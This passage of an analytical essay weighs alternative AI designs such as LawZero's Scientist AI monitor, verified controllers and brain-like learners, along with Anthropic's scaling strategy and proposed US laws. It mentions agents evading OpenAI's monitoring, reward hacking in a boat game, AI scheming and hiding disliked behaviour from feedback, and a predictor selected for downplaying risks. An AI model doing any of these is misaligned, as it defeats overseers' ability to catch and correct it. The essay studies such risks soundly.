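They also acknowledge that a Predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which the Explainer would not reveal. They think their argument still holds because such a Predictor would have to give many wrong answers about safety to cause the harms they consider.

The claim that there is no trade-off is therefore plausible for deception that looks deliberate. But sorting the data may be expensive, and a Predictor that reports its uncertainty honestly may still be much less accurate than a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues treat competitive accuracy as a separate question that depends on further assumptions.

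### A monitor for other companies' agents

LawZero's system checks an answer before releasing it. In one of its examples, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that revealing this number would lead to serious harm. The system withholds the answer because that risk exceeds the risk of saying nothing by too much.

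The same check could apply before an AI agent deletes a file or sends an email. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as systems that Scientist AI would monitor. Scientist AI would then complement frontier models. Every new agent would be another system to monitor, so LawZero could benefit from the growth of the companies whose methods worry Bengio.

LawZero's immediate plan is to build a tool that attaches to existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. She thinks it may eventually have a completely new model that could replace ChatGPT or Claude. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, would consider it a win if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought the tool.

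Several practical problems remain. A limit on the risk of each action may not stop small risks from adding up over a long task. If each action multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.01, the limit may allow every action. After 1,000 actions, the odds are about 21,000 times as high, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole task, but leave the details to later work. Blocking an action can also be dangerous. For example, an agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave doctors without a usable copy.

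False alarms could be the biggest obstacle to sales. Suppose one in every 100,000 actions is harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. In a million actions, it would stop about ten harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. A bank might accept that for large payments but not for every email.

A business could place the monitor between its own computers and Claude without asking Anthropic, but LawZero would need the developers' permission to watch the agents they use internally, where a model that escaped control might do the most damage. The developers already have monitors for these agents, usually built from their own language models. However, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that two researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.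 A monitor with a different design might be less likely to share an agent's blind spots, which gives the developers a reason to try one.

### LawZero's public money

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to the Canadian magazine Be Giant. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* gives the starting sum as US$30 million, which is about the same if Be Giant's figure is in Canadian dollars. The total later passed US$35 million, and in July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, as LawZero (2026) announced.

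Canada and Germany made the largest commitment on 16 September 2026, when they promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars (CAD). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and work with two Canadian data-centre companies to secure its own computing power. Even the full amount would have paid for only about four days of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026. But LawZero doesn't need sales to receive the money, so it can spend years on a design that might not work, which VERSES was never free to do.

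LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", and it has escaped most of the market pressure. Its independence from governments is less secure now that two of them may provide several times as much money as all its donors. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists stronger national AI capacity and less dependence on foreign technology among the two governments' aims. Those aims could keep LawZero funded if public interest in safety fades, but they could also push it to build a Canadian rival to Claude before its monitor is ready.

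LawZero has not yet shown that Scientist AI works. The papers on LawZero's *Research* page present its theory and experiments on ordinary language models, but include no performance test of the Predictor. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. A useful demonstration would have Scientist AI and an ordinary language model review the same actions by AI agents, then compare the harmful actions each missed and the harmless ones each blocked. Until then, LawZero's fundraising success is evidence of Bengio's reputation and governments' concern, but doesn't help a developer decide whether to install the monitor.

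### Anthropic chose to scale

Anthropic's founders also worried that AI could become dangerous, but they took nearly the opposite approach. They left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 to train their own large language models. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. The founders also hoped that a leading developer could set an example for its competitors and have more influence on governments.

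There is fairly good evidence that other companies followed Anthropic on some things. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safety measures for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026.

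Anthropic was one cause among several. METR had helped to develop the idea and promoted it to several companies, and the British government had asked developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Still, a company that sells a competing model can show, as an outside critic cannot, that a developer can adopt such a policy and stay in business.

Outside evaluators are a more recent example. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. About a month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The timing suggests that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, although OpenAI had already given two outside researchers deep access to its monitoring system that summer.

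Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also seems to get more attention from competitors than Bengio did. Bengio was the lead signatory of a 2023 letter asking companies to stop training more powerful models for six months, and Patriquin notes that they carried on. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Part of the reason is that AI had become much more powerful by then. They have also given up nothing so far by supporting a slowdown, since none of them has to slow down until a law or an agreement requires them all to.

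### How competition changed Anthropic

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it, to avoid speeding up the AI race, and used it for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won an enormous audience. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

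TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had also dropped a central pledge of its 2023 policy, which was to pause training if its safety measures fell too far behind its models' abilities. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. That may be true, but it would have been just as true in 2023, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it would apply when competitors were moving fast.

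Anthropic has resisted some commercial pressure. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

In a letter that Transformer published in October, Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave frontier developers. Bengio admits to having once played down the dangers to keep doing enjoyable work, and calls this "motivated reasoning". An employee at Anthropic has a similar motive to believe that scaling is necessary, and also owns shares in the company.

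Defenders of Anthropic can reply that its departure would leave the frontier to companies that care less about safety. If all its safety-minded staff resigned, the company would probably keep training models with less careful people. The case for staying is strongest for safety staff who would be hard to replace, and weaker for staff who make the models more capable, because their work puts more pressure on every other developer.

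Anthropic's overall effect is hard to judge because nobody can know what would have happened without it. Suppose its example reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but the extra competition leaves everyone less time to prepare and raises the chance by three percentage points, to 11%. The strategy would then have made the world less safe even if every rival had copied Anthropic's policies. The record supports the narrower conclusion that Anthropic has influenced how its competitors test their models and what they publish, although all of these companies, including Anthropic, still scale language models.

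### Which laws would help an alternative design?

Law could change the competition more than any single company could. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

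The leaders of the large developers have proposed restrictions of their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that includes outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one.

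| Measure | Where it appears | Who would probably benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Incumbents, unless small developers are exempt |
| Evaluators inside companies | SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft; Amodei's plan | Incumbents that already have them, and makers of monitoring tools |
| Liability for unintended harm to third parties | SAFE AI Act | Makers of verifiers and monitors |
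| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act; Altman and Brockman's plan | Followers of all kinds, including alternative designs |
| Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Nobody by much |

Requiring approval favours large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If an application cost $20 million, Anthropic could pay for it with less than three hours' revenue at its third-quarter rate, while Guide Labs would need more than twice its initial funding. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves. He is partly right, but a law can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the main duties in New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers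 with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

An exemption would not help an alternative design that became powerful enough to need approval. Its builders would depend on what evidence the regulator accepted. A safety proof would not count if officials only ran tests designed for language models, but it could become a major advantage if they set a maximum risk and let each developer choose how to stay below it, as Congress did with car exhaust. Such a rule would suit grid controllers well but be hard to write for a general assistant.

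Liability would help verified systems even if regulators didn't understand them. As in the insurer's case, a company that must pay for its errors recovers the cost of a more reliable system sooner. Liability would especially help LawZero, because a developer that had to pay for its agents' unintended actions could add a monitor without replacing its model. It would do less to restrain a small company with few assets, which might go bankrupt before paying for the damage.

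Limits on capabilities would give slower competitors more time. If a law halved the recent pace on Epoch's index, a 7-point lead would last a year instead of six months. But the Chinese makers of open-weight models are closest to catching up, so they might gain more than anyone with a new design. Amodei's shorter waits would have a smaller effect, and the incumbents could use them to improve products or train staff.

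The choice of measure could even favour a more dangerous design. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as picking from ten equally likely words. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity is easy to game, misses much of what makes a model capable and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Because David Silver's planned system would not learn from human text, it might predict text very badly and stay well within the limit while becoming more capable than any language model.

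## Would an alternative that won still be safe?

If the battery company succeeds, its utility customers will soon ask for versions that also trade electricity or run household heat pumps. The company can refuse and lose the sale, or add features that its proof does not cover. Builders of every alternative design would get similar requests, and a few years of reasonable-looking concessions could remove the property that made the design safer.

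| Design | Why it was meant to be safer | What customers would ask for | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified controller | A proof covers every action | Broader tasks | The proof covers less of what the system does |
| Predictor | It has no goals of its own | An agent that acts on its predictions | The complete system has a goal |
| Interpretable model | Users can trace answers to named concepts | Better answers | More of each answer comes from unnamed concepts |
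| Active inference agent | Engineers can read and edit its beliefs | Richer models, learned from data | The model grows too large for anyone to read |
| World-model planner | It rejects plans with bad predicted results | Longer plans in unfamiliar places | Its predictions, and so its checks, become less reliable |
| Hybrid | Trusted solvers check the language model's work | Tasks that no solver can check | Nothing checks the language model |

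A safety property is most likely to survive if customers are paying for it. The insurers that buy Akur8's software have to justify their prices to regulators, so an opaque version would be little use to them. Businesses that buy AI agents mainly want the work done, so safety properties are less likely to survive in those products.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

LawZero's Predictor only estimates probabilities, but Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee does not rule out using it inside an agent. A short program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each of a thousand plans is to raise a company's sales, then carry out the plan with the highest probability. The Predictor's estimates would be as honest as before, but the complete system would pursue sales. *AI Safety* describes a safer arrangement, in which the agent may take an action only if the action's predicted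 risks are within fixed limits.

Somebody has to choose those limits. Suppose one plan has a 40% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of serious harm, while another has a 55% chance of success and a 2% chance of serious harm. An agent that can accept at most a 1% chance of serious harm picks the first plan, but picks the second if the limit is raised to 3%. A customer who finds the agent too cautious will ask for the higher limit, and a competitor may offer it. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to later work.

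Commercial success could also damage the Predictor itself. Its developers must never choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. Many software companies do this when they test several versions on customers and keep the one that sells best. If customers renew more often when a Predictor plays down risks, this method rewards it for influencing people, even though nobody gave it a goal.

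If each training run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, a company that trains 100 versions and keeps the most popular could raise the chance to about one in 10,000. That is the worst case, in which customers always prefer the dangerous version. Bengio and colleagues would let developers record what happened as ordinary evidence for a later training run, but not use it to choose which version to keep. LawZero can probably follow this rule while governments and donors fund it, but a company that licensed the design would find it harder.

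### Adding opaque parts to a readable model

Guide Labs could try to raise Steerling-8B's benchmark scores by letting unnamed concepts and the unexplained remainder contribute more to its predictions. In the earlier example, named concepts supplied 4.5 of the 6 points for the word "lion". If they supplied only 2 points in a later version, the word's score would still split exactly into its parts, and the company could still call the model interpretable. But deleting every named concept would remove only a third of that score.

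A company could also have a frontier model write the answer and a readable model explain it, which is the kind of arrangement Rudin objects to. Buyers could protect themselves by specifying in the contract how much of each answer must come from named concepts.

### Stretching a proof

The battery controller's proof remains valid when the company adds trading, because the battery still keeps its 30 minutes of reserve. But the proof does not cover the trading, and the controller might learn to hold back power to push up prices. To rule this out, the company would need a model of how other traders respond.

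Even then, a rule against it might fail. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm can stop working once a system optimises for it. For example, if a rule limits how much the controller may raise prices in an hour, the controller could spread the increase over several hours.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that even the original guarantees are weaker than they sound. NASA's engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they checked only for faults in the code and did not prove that the spacecraft would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis it cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

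Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. He expects AI to help with proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon supply the models. He also says that a customer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one in the proof, and cannot tell at all when the AI runs on somebody else's computers.

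Martinez Suñe replies that the framework needs a failure rate that engineers can quantify, not a rate of zero. ARIA's Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that engineers need not simulate a whole body, because a model only has to err on the side of caution. Engineers could check whether any of a virus's proteins might help it enter a human cell, and refuse to make the virus if one might.

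Ammann also suggests limiting the damage from a controller that nobody can fully verify by keeping a simple, trusted backup controller ready. The advanced controller stays in charge only while the backup could still return everything to a safe state, so the verifier has to check only a step or two ahead. For Dickson's problem of matching a proof to a machine, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

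These are good answers for machinery, and the backup controller would suit the battery well. The virus example is more vulnerable to commercial pressure, because Ammann accepts that such a cautious test would also block some helpful gene therapies. A company that wanted to make one would ask for an exception, and the safety of each exception would depend on someone's judgement instead of the proof.

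Ammann agrees that the approach is not promising for chatbots. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, complains in a comment on the essay that advocates point to closed, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI to argue that they are necessary. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he adds that verified tools would not be competitive as a substitute for general AI. His employer sells general AI, but his complaint about the advocates' argument is fair, because success with batteries would be weak evidence that anyone could verify a general assistant.

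A proof may also protect a program's owner better than it protects everyone else. One commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains that engineers can prove that a program does its job and resists attack, but not that it will never harm another system. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the engineers would need a model of all the software the program could reach. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, wants engineers to redesign important infrastructure so that they can verify it. That would help, but it depends on many other organisations buying verified systems.

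### Are some alternatives more dangerous than language models?

Some designs might be dangerous even if their builders made no concessions to customers. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that the world may have "dodged a bullet" because companies commercialised models trained on human text first. Such models pick up values from the text that developers can then adjust, while a system that learns only from rewards lacks that starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, AI agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A similar mistake by a system running a hospital could kill people.

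In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects language models to give way to "brain-like" AI, which would learn mainly through reinforcement, as he thinks brains do. He expects this AI to be "egregiously misaligned and scheming" unless there is a conceptual breakthrough. Shapira says in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes puts the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at 90%.

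His main argument in *Foom & Doom 2* is about where competent behaviour comes from. Language models get theirs largely by imitation. A model that reads thousands of stories about people returning lost wallets becomes more likely to write that it would return one. A brain-like system that watched the same people would learn only that people tend to return wallets. Whether it returned one itself would depend on its rewards, and it might use what it had learned to get its own wallet back.

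Language model developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so their models may be losing some of the advantage that Marblestone describes. Bengio and colleagues also see imitation as a danger, because a model that copies people may copy their drive for self-preservation. Both views could be right, since ordinary human values include a strong wish to stay alive.

People are born with drives that shape what they learn to want, which is one reply to the obvious objection to Byrnes that people have brains and most of them are fairly decent. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the brain as having one part that learns and another, mostly hardwired, that sets the goals and rewards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes looks for a way to give AI something similar. If he finds one, brain-like AI might be safe, but nobody yet knows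 how to program compassion.

People who build such systems think they can control the goals. LeCun wants planners to search only for actions that satisfy the objectives and guardrails their designers built in. Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write those objectives. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton suggest that developers could keep adjusting a system's rewards when people show signs of concern. They also expect the slow pace of real-world experience to limit how fast such systems improve. But they concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods.

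Adjusting the rewards would probably have fixed the boats, because anyone could see them going in circles. Adjusting them would work less well on a system that had learned to hide behavior people dislike, because people's feedback would reward the system for hiding it well.

New designs could also make existing safety methods less useful. Language models often write out their reasoning, so a monitor can read it, though what they write is not always accurate. A JEPA planner compares abstract summaries that contain no words. If a system keeps learning after its release, a test describes only the system as it was when tested. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. This is only Byrnes's impression, but if it is roughly right, much of their work would become obsolete should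 a different design win.

These arguments apply fully to Silver's planned system and partly to LeCun's, which would have a learned world model and built-in objectives. They hardly apply to a battery controller with a proof.

### Would success add to the race?

Founders worried about AI have added competitors to the field before. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the technology, and a group later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. A successful alternative could add another competitor, and it would also show everyone else a new route to powerful AI.

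The sums are still fairly small. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs have each raised about $1 billion, and Odyssey has raised $310 million. Their combined funding would have paid for about two months of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026. But investors can follow a fashion quickly. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding."

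Whether an alternative to large language models makes the world less safe depends partly on how dangerous language models would be without it. Suppose language models have a 50% chance of becoming powerful enough to be dangerous within ten years, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they do. The total risk is 5%. Now add an alternative with an independent 20% chance of becoming that powerful. Assume that the first design to become that powerful determines the outcome, and that each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. The alternative is then first 15% of the time, and language models are first 45% of the time. To keep the total risk at 5%, the alternative's own chance of causing a catastrophe must be no more than about 3.3%, a third of the figure for language models.

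If language models were certain to become that powerful anyway, the alternative would only have to be as safe as they are. But LeCun expects them to stall, which is his main argument for building a new design. If he is right, any risk from the alternative would be a risk we wouldn't otherwise face, which is a reason to be more careful with it.

Several kinds of evidence would help settle the question. Investors' records might show whether the money for new designs would otherwise have gone to language models. If Google or OpenAI began spending heavily on a design soon after a start-up demonstrated it, that would suggest the start-up had sped up the race. The amount of computing power the design needs also matters. If a small group could build powerful AI with modest equipment, as the subtitle of *Foom & Doom 1* ("Brain in a box in a basement") suggests, limits on large data centres would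 not stop it. Builders could also test small versions first. AMI, for example, could publish how often its robots break their built-in constraints in unfamiliar places, and whether this becomes rarer as the planners improve.

The designs with the strongest safety case might indirectly speed up the AI race. Dalrymple expects frontier developers to train their models on verification tasks, which could make those models better programmers, even though a proof about one battery does not itself help anyone build general AI. An accurate Predictor would help anyone building a powerful agent, including someone who planned to remove the safety checks. LawZero could make such uses harder by running the Predictor on its own computers and keeping the trained parameters secret.
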